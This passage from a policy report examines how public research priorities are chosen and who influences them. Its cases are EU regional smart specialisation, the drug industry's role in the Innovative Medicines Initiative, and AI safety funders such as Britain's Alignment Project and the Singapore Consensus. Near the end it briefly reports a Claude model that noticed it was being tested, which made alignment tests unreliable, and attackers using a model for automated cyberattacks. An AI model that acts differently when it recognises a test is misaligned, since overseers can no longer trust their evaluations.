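| Other, within a priority | 2% (unclear) | 17% (unclear) |
| Digital, outside the priorities | 35% | 18% (unclear) |
| Other, outside the priorities | 20% | 20% |

Serafini and colleagues emphasise the 54 per cent and conclude that digital projects within the priorities clearly outperformed the rest. In a later version, published in *Industrial and Corporate Change* in 2025, they report that these projects also raised employment and labour productivity. The productivity result differs from Pomorskie's, perhaps because it concerns the funded firms rather than whole industries in which most firms had no grant.

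The rest of the table gives the priorities less support. For non-digital projects, being within a priority made no visible difference, with the second column giving 17 per cent inside the priorities and 20 per cent outside. The 17 per cent result is unclear and the 20 per cent result is not, mainly because the first comes from 1,852 firms and the second from 15,618. These results do not show whether non-digital priority projects succeeded or failed.

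Digital projects within the priorities did far better than those outside them in the second column, 54 per cent against 18, but slightly worse in the first, 30 against 35. Serafini and colleagues prefer the second column because its sample is larger. But firms with digital priority projects differ from the average Italian firm with a grant. Large firms were about three times as likely as one-person firms to have such a project, and the researchers adjusted for a firm's location and sector but not its size. The first column compares more similar firms and shows no benefit from the priorities.

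About 70 per cent of the digital priority projects came under one heading, "Smart Factory". Nearly any manufacturer could fit under it, so the good result may be due more to modern machinery than to a region discovering its own strengths.

The gains were also concentrated in the north. Across all grants, Serafini and colleagues found substantial gains for northern firms, no gain for firms in central Italy and no clear gain for those in the south. Yet central Italy had the largest share of digital priority projects, at 24 per cent compared with 17 per cent in the north. If these projects were as effective as the headline figure suggests, one would expect some gain there.

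### An earlier programme and two indirect tests

An Italian programme that predated smart specialisation but worked similarly allows a cleaner test. It paid firms and research bodies in the poorer southern regions to do industrial research together. *Cohesion Policy Incentives for Collaborative Industrial Research* (Crescenzi, de Blasio and Giua, 2020) evaluated it with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares firms just above and just below the pass mark in a competition for grants. If the pass mark is 60, projects that scored 61 and 59 are almost equally good, but only the first gets money, so any later gap between the two groups of firms is probably due to the grant.

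The programme showed little sign of raising investment, value added or employment on average. Firms in low-technology industries did benefit, perhaps because banks are reluctant to lend them money for innovative projects. This study design is more believable than the others, and its result is more modest. Strictly, the result applies only to projects near the pass mark, and the best projects may have done better. The design also compares funded and rejected projects under the same priorities, so it cannot show whether the priorities were right.

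The result for low-technology firms is relevant to whether public funding led to research that would not otherwise have happened (additionality). The firms that gained most seem to have been those that could not easily have paid for the research themselves, and such firms are unlikely to dominate a consultation about new technology.

Two other publications are cited in discussions of whether smart specialisation works, but neither tests what regions chose. Rigby and colleagues (2022), in *Do EU Regions Benefit from Smart Specialisation Principles?*, used patents to track which technologies European cities moved into over several decades. Cities that moved into complex technologies close to their existing ones tended to grow faster. Inventors and firms made these moves, not governments, and mostly before any region had written a strategy. The association supports the principle behind the policy,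 but it doesn't show what happens when governments use that principle to set priorities.

The second is a simulation with RHOMOLO, the European Commission's model of regional economies. *Economic Modelling to Evaluate Smart Specialisation* (Barbero et al., 2022) takes the research spending targets that southern European regions had set in their strategies and calculates what would happen to the economy if the regions met them. The model assumes that research spending raises productivity, so a region that chose its fields badly would get much the same simulated result as one that chose well, as long as both spent the same amount.

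### The missing EU evaluation

The European Commission could have evaluated the policy much better than any of these researchers, since it designed the policy and sets the conditions for its funding, but for a long time it did not try. The European Court of Auditors (2025) reported that nobody had evaluated smart specialisation at EU level. According to Science|Business' *Auditors urge greater links between regional and EU innovation strategies* (2025), the Commission had also not evaluated the overall performance of the regional fund's spending on research and innovation. Annemie Turtelboom, who led the auditors' review, said she would have expected an evaluation after ten years.

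The Commission had ordered an outside study, due later in 2025. Prognos and CSIL's work for it that year included surveys and case studies, which can show how regions used the policy but not what would have happened without it. Regions are supposed to evaluate their own strategies, but many, especially the less innovative ones, told the auditors they found this difficult.

Four fifths of the authorities in the auditors' survey said they would write a similar strategy even if the EU did not require one. But after more than a decade and tens of billions of euros, the EU could not say whether the fields in those strategies had done well.

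An evaluator can still collect data on jobs and output, but can no longer recover which proposals each region rejected or who made them. The Commission would have had to require regions to record this from the start, in 2013, when it would have taken little effort.

### Do stakeholders' priorities perform badly?

The evidence does not show whether priorities named by stakeholders perform well or badly. None of these studies compares them with priorities that someone else chose, and none records who proposed each priority.

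No study found that naming an industry significantly harmed it. Firms that received grants generally grew, at least in Pomorskie and northern Italy, though probably by less than the headline figures. Across the 102 regions, naming an industry had no detectable effect on average. That result covers choices by firms, professors, consultants and ministers alike, so it doesn't isolate the effect of consultation, though it is sometimes read that way. The effect of any one industry would also have been hard to detect.

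A good result would not prove that the priorities were well chosen. Suppose a region spends €10 million on a field that its largest firms recommended and gains €15 million. If the same money would have gained €25 million in a field that nobody at the workshop worked in, the region has lost €10 million by taking the firms' advice, but every study described above would still record a gain. A government can use studies that compare funded with unfunded industries to decide whether to spend the money, but not to decide whose advice to seek.

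The argument that consultation failed to deliver what mattered most, a choice of related industries, is shaky. It combines the finding that regions' lists were little better than random on relatedness with Lo Conte and colleagues' belief that related choices did much better than others. The evidence for that belief is weak, and nobody knows whether officials acting alone would have picked more related industries or fewer.

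All these studies also measure success by firms' output, jobs or productivity, so even a clear result would not show whether industry chooses safety research well.

The missing comparison may still be possible in Poland. The World Bank team's data cover all 16 regions from 2008 to 2020, under one national government and one set of EU rules. A few regions, including Pomorskie, let firms and researchers propose the priorities from the start, while others set them from the top down. Someone could check whether the chosen industries did better in the first group than in the second, relative to the same industries elsewhere in the country. This would address the right question, but the answer would be rough with so few regions, and regions that consult properly are probably better governed in other ways too.

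## Medical research: what happened when firms helped choose public priorities

Medical research is a closer comparison with AI safety than regional growth is, because its public funders pay for knowledge rather than the growth of local firms, and drug companies often know more of the relevant science than officials do. Research that helps patients can also reduce a company's profits. For example, a drug company has little reason to suggest a trial comparing exercise with its patented drug for back pain, because it would lose sales if exercise worked as well. Research priorities are easier to check in medicine than in AI safety, because health agencies estimate how many people each disease kills or disables, which gives critics an outside measure of need to compare them with.

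### How drug companies chose topics

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) was a partnership between the European Commission and EFPIA, the trade association of Europe's large drug companies. It began in 2008, and its second phase, IMI2, ran from 2014 to 2021. The Commission put about €1.45 billion into IMI2 projects, EFPIA's side contributed €1.3 billion, and other partners added €0.2 billion. The drug companies mostly contributed staff time and other resources instead of cash. The EU money went to universities, small firms, patient groups and regulators. The drug companies received none of it, but they could still influence what those organisations worked on.

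Industry began helping to set the agenda before the partnership existed. The Commission asked EFPIA to identify the main barriers to innovation in European health research, and EFPIA's answer laid the foundations for IMI, according to *More private than public* (2020). Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, published this critical report with Global Health Advocates.

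The European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024) describes how IMI2 chose research topics. In 16 of IMI2's 23 calls for proposals, a group of companies first committed to a topic, and universities and others then competed to join them. Companies drafted each topic's text with help from IMI's office, which formally consulted the Commission, national governments and a scientific committee. Anyone could suggest a topic through the website, but in these calls a suggestion went ahead only if companies agreed to work on it.

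The Commission and EFPIA each had five of the ten seats on the governing board and half of the votes. When members could not agree, a decision needed three quarters of the votes, so either side could block the other.

### The declined proposal on epidemics

In March 2018 the Commission proposed that IMI take up "biopreparedness", meaning readiness for epidemics, as a "regulatory topic", but industry rejected the idea. Corporate Europe Observatory found this in the minutes of a board meeting and published it in a report in May 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. In the accompanying announcement, Corporate Europe Observatory's *New reports* (2020), the two groups went further and accused industry lobbies of preventing meaningful investment in epidemic preparedness.

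Unlike the smart specialisation strategies, the minutes show who proposed a priority and who turned it down. They are good evidence that companies changed a public decision, but they do not show how much the public lost as a result. A regulatory topic may have concerned procedures for approving vaccines rather than the vaccines themselves, and a project that started in 2018 might have helped little against a new virus two years later. The companies may also have thought this work belonged to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that already funded vaccines for epidemics.

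The wider accusation is harder to judge. Corporate Europe Observatory searched IMI's projects for 25 research areas that the World Health Organization (WHO) had named as priorities in 2013. Seven areas, including conditions affecting newborns and severe bleeding after childbirth, had no projects. Another four, including malaria and HIV, had at most one loosely connected project. Alzheimer's disease and other dementias had 17, diabetes 12 and cancer 10, and companies were already investing heavily in all three. The search was crude, since it found no projects on ischaemic heart disease although IMI listed three on cardiovascular disease.

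Measured by money instead of projects, however, infectious diseases were IMI2's largest area, with €708 million of about €1.83 billion by the end of 2019, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021). Brain disorders, which include Alzheimer's, received €232 million. So companies did not keep infections off the agenda. But some of this money went to Ebola, which IMI had left off its original agenda and added at the Commission's request after the 2014 outbreak. IMI projects supported trials of an Ebola vaccine that regulators later authorised. In March 2020, IMI launched a €45 million call for coronavirus treatments and tests. These cases show that companies were willing to help once an epidemic had started, but not that they were willing to prepare for one.

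IMI's office told the campaigners that its remit was the health of European citizens and that other EU programmes covered some of the missing diseases. Corporate Europe Observatory replied that HIV was spreading in parts of Europe and that IMI's legal basis did not restrict it to European needs. After exchanging letters with IMI, the campaigners reissued Corporate Europe Observatory's report, *More Private than Public*, in July with a new subtitle for its section on Ebola, according to the report's web page.

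EFPIA's *statement on the Corporate Europe Observatory Report on the Innovative Medicines Initiative* called the report biased and listed what IMI had produced, including 69 new drug targets and eight clinical trial networks. It did not mention the biopreparedness proposal. These results show that IMI achieved something, but they have no bearing on whether companies steered it away from other work.

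The Commission acknowledged part of the problem in its 2021 assessment, which made the case for a successor to IMI. It repeated a 2017 expert evaluation's finding that many stakeholders thought the choice of topics lacked transparency and was dominated by EFPIA's members. The experts also praised IMI for getting competing companies to work together on problems that none could solve alone.

### What the evaluations measured

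IMI had no agreed set of performance indicators until 2017, nine years after it began. The consultancy Prognos, which wrote the European Commission's 2024 evaluation, concluded that IMI2 met most of its targets. Companies in the projects adopted 524 new tools and processes, against a target of 50. Patients' and health professionals' organisations took part in 63 per cent of projects, below the target of 80 per cent.

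These figures measure how useful IMI was to its participants more than whether it chose the right topics. Prognos noted that the indicators were difficult to link to priorities set outside the programme, such as the WHO's. It also interviewed only 20 people, all of whom ran, governed or took part in the programme.

The evaluation does not settle whether companies would have done the research anyway. It measured additionality by dividing the partners' contributions by the Commission's, which gave 1.035. As Prognos pointed out, the partnership's rules required the two sides to match contributions, so the ratio was bound to be close to 1. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an early EFPIA statement that IMI projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". The campaigners treat this as an admission that the public was paying for the industry's own research. But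 EFPIA was describing a saving, and there is a benefit when ten companies do something once instead of ten times. Whether the public shares in that benefit depends on what the companies do with the money they save.

### What the successor changed

Before the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI) replaced IMI in November 2021, an alliance of public-interest groups asked the Commission to let public health needs drive the choice of priorities and to make the governance more balanced (SOMO, *Letter about European Partnership on Innovative Health*).

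The Commission mainly brought more industries into IHI. Trade associations for medical devices, imaging and biotechnology joined the drug companies, and industry and the Commission now have four board seats each. Companies usually proposed the priorities under IMI2, but now both sides propose ideas and must agree on them. IHI also gave a larger role to the web portal for outside suggestions. It planned more calls in which companies and universities form a team from the start, although participants must cover at least 45 per cent of a project's cost themselves, which is difficult without a company.

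A new advisory panel has 18 members, including four from industry and six from the wider healthcare community, such as patients and regulators. Industry had no seats on the scientific committee that the panel replaced. The panel can advise the board but not overrule it.

The extra industries should provide some check on each other, but not when research might lead patients to buy fewer products of any kind. Industry also kept half of the board's votes, so it can still block a proposal, and biopreparedness could fail in the same way today. The European Commission later pursued biopreparedness separately. Its *Proposal for a European Research & Innovation Partnership for pandemic preparedness* describes a separate partnership that would develop its research agenda with the member states.

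### What companies study with their own money

IMI is one case, and there is much more research on what companies choose to fund on their own. Alice Fabbri and colleagues mapped this research in a 2018 *scoping review*, a type of review that does not combine studies into a single estimate. They found 36 articles on industry sponsorship and research agendas, in fields from medicine to mining. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the results.

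In 19 of the articles, researchers compared study topics by funder. Industry tended to favour research on things it could sell. Medical companies funded research on drugs and devices, while food companies favoured studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, over studies of whole diets. In a related review of the research of Coca-Cola and another food company, more than 40 per cent of the projects concerned physical activity, a topic that draws attention away from the part sugary drinks play in obesity.

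A company that sponsors research on its own products, though, is not advising a government and has not distorted any public decision. Its spending shows what it values, but if consulted, it might recommend either the same topics or the research it is unwilling to pay for itself.

Seven of the articles come closer to the question because they draw on internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies. These companies drew up research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, then spread the agendas to outsiders through conferences, committees and joint projects. Companies could use a government consultation in the same way. But these industries faced unusually strong evidence that their products or operations did harm, so their behaviour probably shows how bad things can get rather than what is typical.

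The last ten articles report surveys and interviews of researchers. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied, commercial work. Researchers' opinions about industry's proper role tended to depend on whether they accepted its money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* reports that other studies have found no significant skew in university research, but also warns that researchers may not notice what influences them.

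### The James Lind Alliance method

In Britain, the James Lind Alliance helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on which questions about treatments most need research. It works through partnerships, each devoted to one condition or area of care. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*.

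A partnership starts by gathering questions. It uses open-ended surveys, online and by post, to ask patients, carers and clinicians what they would like research to answer. It also searches the scientific literature. An information specialist then merges similar questions with help from patients and clinicians.

The partnership next checks whether research has already answered each question. It looks for a *systematic review*, a study that collects and assesses all the trials on a subject. A question stays on the list if there is no reliable review from the past three years, or if the review leaves the answer uncertain. For example, if a review estimates that a treatment's effect lies between a 20 per cent fall in relapses and a 10 per cent rise, the question stays because the range includes zero. If the range excluded zero, someone with clinical knowledge would still have to confirm that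 the effect was large enough to matter to patients.

In the last stage, ranking, patients, carers and clinicians first vote for one or two months, usually online, to reduce the list to at most 30 questions. The partnership tracks who has voted to see whether one group dominates. Workshop participants then split into small groups, each with a neutral facilitator, and discuss and rank the questions in up to three rounds. The facilitators add up the scores after each round and change the groups' membership at least once, so that no one can spend the whole day persuading the same few people. Finally, the whole workshop agrees on a top ten.

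Companies have no vote on the priorities, but the method still uses their published trials, because systematic reviews include them. It cannot use evidence that companies have kept to themselves. It also does not remove every interest, since a physiotherapist may sincerely overrate physiotherapy. Patients are better placed to ask about the treatments they live with than about a biological mechanism they have never heard of.

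The method has turned up questions that specialists had missed. The asthma partnership gave high priority to breathing exercises. The chair of a British group of respiratory researchers said the subject would otherwise never have emerged with so much support. A funder then paid for a randomised trial.

### What patients and clinicians wanted studied

Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with a random sample of 1,682 trials that recruited patients in Britain and were registered between 2003 and 2012. They classified every treatment mentioned in the priorities or the trials. The table gives the percentages from their erratum (2015), which corrected an error in the original paper.

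| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Psychological and physical therapies, education, care services and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The last column is unsurprising and need not worry a public funder, because if companies pay for drug trials, public money can go to treatments that nobody owns. The middle column is more troubling because universities, charities and public bodies also tested drugs about twice as often as patients and clinicians asked for them. Company funding cannot directly explain that gap. Crowe and colleagues suggest that it arises because researchers rarely ask patients what they want to know, and because a pill is easier to test than a therapy or a new way of organising care.

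The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The trials covered every kind of disease, while the 14 lists covered conditions such as tinnitus, pressure ulcers and cleft lip, for which drugs may matter less. Because partnerships remove questions that research has already answered, their lists also lean towards neglected topics. Iain Chalmers, one of the researchers who made the comparison, had a stake in the result because he had co-founded the Alliance.

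*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* examines research on the care of people who are on kidney dialysis or close to needing it. Only about 20 per cent of that research addressed any of the ten questions that these patients and their caregivers ranked highest, and four of the ten received almost no attention.

Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chalmers and others that is the closest thing to a test of who should set the agenda. It covered trials that Britain's main non-commercial funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the charities mostly chose among proposals that researchers sent in, and they funded a narrow range of trials, mainly of drugs for cancer and heart disease. The health departments and the National Health Service mostly decided what they wanted to know and then asked for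 proposals. Their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and disease.

This suggests that a public funder that sets its own questions gets different research from one that waits for experts to apply. However, none of the studies discussed here randomly assigned the power to set the agenda, and these funders already had different jobs. For example, a department that runs hospitals needs to know about nursing and physiotherapy regardless of who advises it.

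## Who helps to set the agenda of public AI safety programmes

Like the health departments in that comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote down what it wanted to know about alignment and then asked researchers for proposals. Companies could still influence the result in several ways, some much easier to trace than others.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by the time it announced its first grants. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added after the launch. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives no figure for any other backer. Amazon's cloud business supplies computing credits, worth up to £5 million at the launch according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Anthropic also supplies computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches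 £15 million AI alignment project*. Microsoft also backs the project, but its contribution is unclear. The rest are mostly foundations, public bodies and venture capital funds in Britain, Canada and Australia, with the venture capital intended for grant holders who have something to sell.

UK AISI's own researchers chose the topics. Hilton (2025), in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, explains that they chose to focus on areas they think AI safety researchers underrate. Many of the questions are meant for people outside the field, such as economists and cognitive scientists. This is a sensible way to find work that would not otherwise be funded, since companies are less likely to be paying for research on neglected topics already. But it relies heavily on the researchers' judgement of what is neglected. *Our priority research areas*, also from UK AISI, acknowledges that some subfields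 got more detail because the institute or its collaborators had already worked on them.

The same page suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. Applicants can therefore bring a company's priorities to the fund without anyone from the company attending a meeting.

Seven expert advisers guide the project's direction. UK AISI lists one of them, Sydney Levine (marked "TBC"), as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, and the other six under universities or non-profits. One of the six, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported at the launch. Kolter became an adviser before OpenAI joined the funders, so his appointment was not a result of its gift. But the institute's list shows only one adviser with a company post when there are two.

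The academics also have interests. LawZero, a non-profit that the adviser Yoshua Bengio founded, won one of the first 60 grants. It may well have deserved the money, and the institute does not list advisers among the people who assessed proposals. Two other advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, are theoretical computer scientists, and both praise the project for seeking provable guarantees, which are their field's speciality. As in the European regions, some of the people advising the funder belong to the community that applies for its grants.

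UK AISI received more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its staff helped the shortlisted teams improve their proposals, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each funder to score applications "according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. It does not explain how much those scores count, or whether a company can decline to fund a project that the reviewers liked.

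OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could afford. The timing supports this, because reviewers had already assessed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI joined. Anthropic and Amazon backed the project from the start, so they had more opportunity to use their right to score proposals, but the guidance does not show whether they did.

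The institute is also better placed than most funders to judge what companies tell it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. Evans would have approved of the expertise and the close ties, but hiring from the companies raises Kwak's worry about cultural capture.

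The institute had expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026. Applications have since closed, and it now thinks a similar programme is unlikely that year, though it plans other academic grants. Only one round has been completed, so nobody can yet check whether the topics moved towards the companies' interests after more companies began to pay.

### The US consortium and research plan

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium that works on how to measure and test AI. It began in early 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST (2024) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and Adobe among the founding members, along with universities, a trade union institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also names Microsoft, Google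 and OpenAI as members.

Consortium members contribute expertise, products, data or models under a cooperative research agreement. US law does not let an agency pay its partners under such an agreement, so the consortium has no grants for companies to influence. Companies may care more about its work than they would about grants, because a widely used test affects how every customer compares their products, while a grant affects one laboratory.

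In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium and widened the consortium's scope. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, with six task groups. The consortium's work now includes promoting AI technology developed in the United States. Companies that sell AI would presumably welcome this, but their approval does not make it capture. The government had removed "safety" from the name of NIST's AI institute about a year earlier, and officials may have changed the consortium to match. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, so an organisation that had joined to work on safety had to accept the new aims or leave.

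Under NIST's rules, each member's agreement must name everyone who contributes, including people who help informally or briefly, so NIST should know exactly who takes part. But a full register would not show who suggested the six task groups or who objected to them.

The 2025 call for comments on the US national AI research plan could be more useful for studying influence, because each written comment has an author and a date. A researcher could check whether companies' proposals reached the plan more often than similar proposals from universities or private citizens. A match would not prove influence, since officials may have had the same idea before reading the comment. The plan also only sets research directions, while Congress and individual agencies decide how much money each kind of research gets.

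### Europe and Canada

Industry's role is more formal in the EU. The AI, Data and Robotics partnership is between the European Commission and Adra, an association founded in 2021 by three networks of researchers and two bodies with many company members. The Commission planned to contribute up to €1.3 billion through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and the private side promised to match it. The partnership covers AI in general, and safety is only one of its concerns.

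Adra drafts a research agenda and suggests topics for Horizon Europe's calls. The Commission then writes the work programmes, and representatives of the member states vote on them. Adra therefore formally has less power than the drug companies had in the Innovative Medicines Initiative, where they could block a topic. But officials who start from Adra's draft may still keep much of it. Comparing Adra's suggestions with the published calls, year by year, would show how much they kept.

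Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research charity, manages projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council runs those that the government requests. Researchers and officials therefore choose the topics, and companies can influence the choice only informally, if at all. The institute and CIFAR also back Britain's Alignment Project, so some Canadian money supports an agenda that British officials wrote.

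### Who took part in the Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is easier to examine than any of these programmes, because both editions name their participants and anyone can compare the topics. It came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025, where more than 100 people discussed what AI safety research should cover. The first edition (Singapore AISI, 2025) describes itself as a living document. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a revised edition in July 2026, after a second conference in May.

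*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how a planning committee of eight academics wrote a draft before the first conference, sent it to everyone attending, and revised it several times in response to comments. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that 33 governments backed, and on 13 other named sources. Three of those were research agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the draft included these companies' ideas before their employees arrived in Singapore.

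The table counts each person in the published lists once, under their first listed employer. University-linked institutes such as Mila in Montreal count as universities, and government-backed laboratories count as public bodies. The 2026 figures leave out five people who served only on the secretariat, because the 2025 list had no such group.

| Type of employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 37 | 26 |
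| Governments and other public bodies | 30 | 26 |
| Non-profit organisations | 26 | 35 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 20 | 20 |
| Unclear | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **113** | **115** |

Companies supplied 18 per cent of the participants in 2025 and 17 per cent in 2026. Even if all eight participants with unclear affiliations worked for companies, the 2026 share would be 24 per cent. Company staff were therefore a minority at both conferences, whereas companies are the only outside advisers DARPA mentions at its workshop.

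The rule for people with two posts hardly affects the company figures, since using the second post instead would move one person out of the company row in 2025 and nobody in 2026. Posts that the lists leave out are a bigger problem. The 2025 list gives Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon but not his post at OpenAI. Dan Hendrycks is listed under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2025 and under the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, in 2026. He is one of four people who moved into the non-profit row between the two years, so nearly half of the apparent rise in non-profit participants comes from people who had attended before.

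The mix of companies changed more than the total did. In 2025, 11 participants worked for large American developers, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google, and none worked for a large Chinese one. In 2026, six worked for large American developers and four worked for Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. About 35 people are on both lists, but none of them is listed in both years as an employee of the same frontier developer.

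The drafters changed much less. All eight members of the 2025 committee stayed for the second edition, and six people joined them, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Industry thus went from no seats out of eight to one out of 14. Two of the second edition's three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had helped to write the first.

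Drafters probably have more influence than audience members, since they decide which comments to accept. But attending in either role doesn't prove that someone had influence, and neither edition records which suggestions the drafters rejected or who made them. Interviews with the people involved could reveal more.

### What changed between the two editions

Most of the 2025 topics survived, although the drafters moved many of them under new headings.

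| Change in 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Kept | Tests for dangerous capabilities, loss-of-control risk, truthfulness, robustness to attack, interpretability, oversight of highly capable systems |
| Added, or given a section of their own | Society's resilience to AI failures, openly downloadable models, AI agents, models that notice they are being tested, companies' internal use of AI |
| Dropped as separate topics | Resistance to distillation, corrigibility, targeted model editing, deliberately flawed test models |
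| Merged or moved | Measurement science (now part of testing), safety by design (now part of verification), off-switches (now in a companion report on agents) |

According to IMDA, the Singapore agency that organised the conferences, AI had changed a great deal since the first one. The new topics largely reflect those changes. Agents had spread quickly, and criminals were using AI more to carry out cyberattacks and make sexual abuse images. Openly downloadable models, which anyone can alter, were only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

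Some of the additions suit companies. Bengio and colleagues call worries about reliability and security a leading obstacle to businesses adopting AI agents. They also say the companion report meets an industry need, and frontier model developers supplied material for it. Research on agent safety complements the agents that companies sell, so Stigler's theory would predict that companies support it, though the research would also protect the public.

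Other additions are less comfortable for companies. The 2026 edition proposes research into ways for outside authorities to find out how developers use their most capable models internally. It also asks why some companies failed to apply existing safeguards. It warns against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. The warning appears in the discussion of how weaker systems might supervise stronger ones, which the edition notes could also help companies build more powerful AI. If companies had controlled the drafting, they would probably have left these passages out.

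It is harder to explain why distillation research disappeared from the list in 2026, even though IMDA mentions distillation among the developments since the first edition. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and a rival can use it to copy a company's expensive model cheaply. Research on how to prevent this would directly benefit the companies with the best models, so capture by those companies should have kept it on the list. But fewer participants now came from American developers, and employees of Chinese companies had joined. Distillation was already contentious between the two countries because OpenAI had said in January 2025 that it suspected DeepSeek, a Chinese company, of distilling its models. The drafters may have removed the topic because they could no longer agree on it.

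One could tell a similar story about corrigibility, which is research into making sure that a powerful AI system will let people change its goals or shut it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, did much of the early work. The institute's head, Malo Bourgon, took part in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list, and corrigibility is no longer a topic.

Both stories are weak evidence. Nearly 80 people left the list and 80 joined it, so almost any change of topic will coincide with the arrival or departure of somebody who cared about it. The drafters may also have wanted a shorter text, or thought that other headings already covered the same material. A record of comments on the draft could help distinguish between these explanations.

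### Why a stable list does not prove lock-in

Most topics could survive each revision of the list because of lock-in, or because they are hard problems that nobody has solved in a year. For example, researchers still cannot rule out dangerous capabilities by testing a model, so it would be odd to drop that topic in 2026 just to show that the list can change.

A topic that stayed on the list after the reasons for it had gone would be better evidence of lock-in. The nearest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Song and colleagues asked for methods that could beat simpler ones. A year later, Bengio and colleagues kept the topic but wrote that it was still unclear how much unique practical value the techniques offer. Keeping it seems reasonable for now, because they want researchers to find out whether the techniques have an advantage. It would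 look more like lock-in if several later editions repeated both the doubt and the recommendation.

Some of the conditions for lock-in are present. The same core group drafted both editions, and long passages of the first reappear almost unchanged in the second. This may reflect continued agreement, or only that editing a text is easier than writing a new one. On the other hand, nobody's salary depended directly on the list, and the drafters removed several topics and gave new ones a lot of space, which the working groups in Extremadura had little reason to do.

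This is also why the Singapore Consensus can do less harm than a bad list of regional priorities. It advises funders but has no money to allocate, and it barely ranks its topics. The 2026 edition highlights some as especially important, but its contributors acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to prioritise the rest. A funder could cite it in support of almost any technical project on AI safety. As with the longest smart specialisation strategies, whoever awards the grants then makes the real choice.

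The scope of the list matters more than the order of its priorities. Both editions exclude research on AI policy, such as how to regulate developers or hold them liable, because the organisers limited the discussion to technical research. No participant had to argue against those topics to keep them off the list. Yet according to the 2026 edition, technical solutions alone are far from sufficient, and existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. On sexual abuse images, it finds the science comparatively mature and the main obstacle to be getting companies to adopt it. A funder that took its whole agenda from this list could spend a lot on new methods without funding any research into why companies do not use existing ones.

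### The case for involving companies

The best argument for consulting companies is that they see failures before almost anyone else. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight. Until a model is released, almost no one except the company's employees has seen its failures. A funder that does not talk to them has to choose research topics based on what it knows about older models.

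Apollo Research recently tested one of Anthropic's Claude models, which often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was, and Anthropic published that conclusion. A funder unaware of this might have kept paying for similar tests. The Singapore priorities now include tests that models cannot recognise.

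Companies also see how people misuse their products. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated series of cyberattacks. University researchers could have shown that such attacks were possible, but only Anthropic had the logs to show that they had happened and how its safeguards had failed.

Knowing about failures that companies never publish could be even more valuable to a funder. Suppose it is considering ten safety techniques, each of which would cost £1 million to develop. If a company has already seen four of them fail on a large model, telling the funder could save £4 million. University researchers could rarely have given the same warning. OpenAI argues that it and similar laboratories are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing.

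Companies can help researchers as much by lending them resources such as computing as by giving advice. A cognitive scientist with a good idea about alignment may have no way to test it on a realistic system. Through the Alignment Project, that scientist can get money from a government and computing from Amazon. Excluding companies would protect the funder's independence, but it would confine many grant holders to small models whose behaviour may not carry over to the models people use.

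This is a strong case for asking companies for facts and resources, but a much weaker one for letting them rank topics. OpenAI partly concedes this in the same announcement, writing that in many useful kinds of research "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It recommends that outsiders pursue theoretical and exploratory ideas that may not fit any one company's plans, including research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. OpenAI gains some goodwill by recommending this, but it is also advising funders to support work that might show its own approach to be mistaken. That should make the advice more believable than a request for more money for the company's favourite topic.

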